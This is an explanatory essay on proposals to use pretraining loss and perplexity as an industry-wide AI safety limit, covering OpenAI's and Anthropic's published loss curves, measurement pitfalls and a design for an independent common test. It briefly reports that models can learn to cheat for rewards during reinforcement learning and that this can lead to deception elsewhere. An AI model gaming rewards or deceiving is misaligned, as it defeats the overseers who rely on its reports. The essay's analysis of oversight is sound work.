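Keeping training methods secret may slow AI development, but the company that has a method can still use it. Secrecy also becomes less useful over time. DeepMind waited six months to release AlphaFold 3's code, and an AI developer could publish a model's recipe when it retires the model. More than three years after GPT-4's release, disclosing its true training compute would probably not help rivals much.

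Withholding data sources for fear of copyright claims protects the company more than the public. The company can still disclose how many tokens it trained on, or what share of a test it found in its training data, because neither figure identifies a book.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures it had long kept private for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety limits. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

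Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester looks up the probability the model gave to each correct token, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its loss is about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. OpenAI's charts show the loss (also called log-perplexity) of base models, before reinforcement learning and other later training.

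The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. It also reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (47%), and that Pachocki expects the next important set of abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 (about 50%).

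Under the proposal, developers would agree not to pass a certain loss until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He also called for common ways to test models and for companies to check one another's safety claims. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea of agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

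### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's figures

Outsiders quickly used the new data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

Anyone can repeat that calculation, but the figures don't explain the change. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the seven-fold speed-up would reflect catching up and might not last.

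OpenAI's chart gives dates but no training compute. Raschka asks for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis, which would help show where the improvement came from. If the new models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, OpenAI only used more compute, but if they lie below it, OpenAI also found better methods or data.

OpenAI tested the models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Outsiders can't search the training data for near-copies of that code. Such copies would lower the loss, just as paraphrased questions raise a benchmark score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

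OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the figures correct for that. Suppose the logarithms for a passage of 4,000 characters add up to 900. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If a new tokenizer cuts it into 900 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the loss is 1.00, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Reporting the loss per character removes the problem, because dividing 900 by 4,000 gives 0.225 in both cases.

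### Anthropic's figures and objections

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, lists figures from the article that show how much this matters:

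| OpenAI model | Loss, from OpenAI | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model by Anthropic's measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that such a limit would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Models sometimes learn to cheat for rewards during this training, and Anthropic has found that such cheating can lead to deception in other situations.

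This is a good objection to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements". Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, suggests paying at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of building new models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model with lower perplexity doesn't always make more correct predictions. Suppose there are only two possible tokens at each step. One model gives the correct token a probability of 0.51 twice, so its top prediction is right both times and its average loss is 0.67. Another gives it 0.99 and then 0.45, so its top prediction is right only once, but its average loss is 0.40. A large difference in loss between two language models is probably meaningful, but readers can't infer specific abilities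 directly from it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that Anthropic had redacted its own perplexity scores from METR's November assessment, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic withheld the scores for fear of accelerating other developers, then decided within a month that it could publish them.

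### One number from two private tests

OpenAI and Anthropic currently each measure loss on their own code and in their own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If OpenAI reports 0.75 and Anthropic reports 0.70, outsiders can't tell which model predicts text better, and a shared limit of 0.70 would mean something different at each company.

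Mowshowitz thinks this is acceptable at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company is the most useful information. That is true for someone watching the pace of progress, but it isn't enough for an agreement between competitors, because a company could stay under a limit by choosing a harder text, counting tokens differently or moving some training to a later stage. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for an outside check, while Kaplan suggests evaluators inside the companies and independent testers.

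A common test would have to score every model on the same text, per character. The text would have to be new, so that no developer could have trained on it. An evaluator could commit to the text in advance, run every company's model on it, and then release it with the scores. None of this would reveal a model's architecture, data or training method.

Outsiders couldn't run the whole test themselves, because companies normally sell models only after the later stages of training, which change the probabilities. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out that a company could offer a language model without the rest of the product around it, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. That would let anyone measure the loss of released models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chart also includes three unreleased internal models from August, September and November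 2026, and an evaluator would need access inside the company to test those. But anyone could run Apertus or Olmo on the published text, check the evaluator's scores for those models, and see how far ahead the closed ones were.
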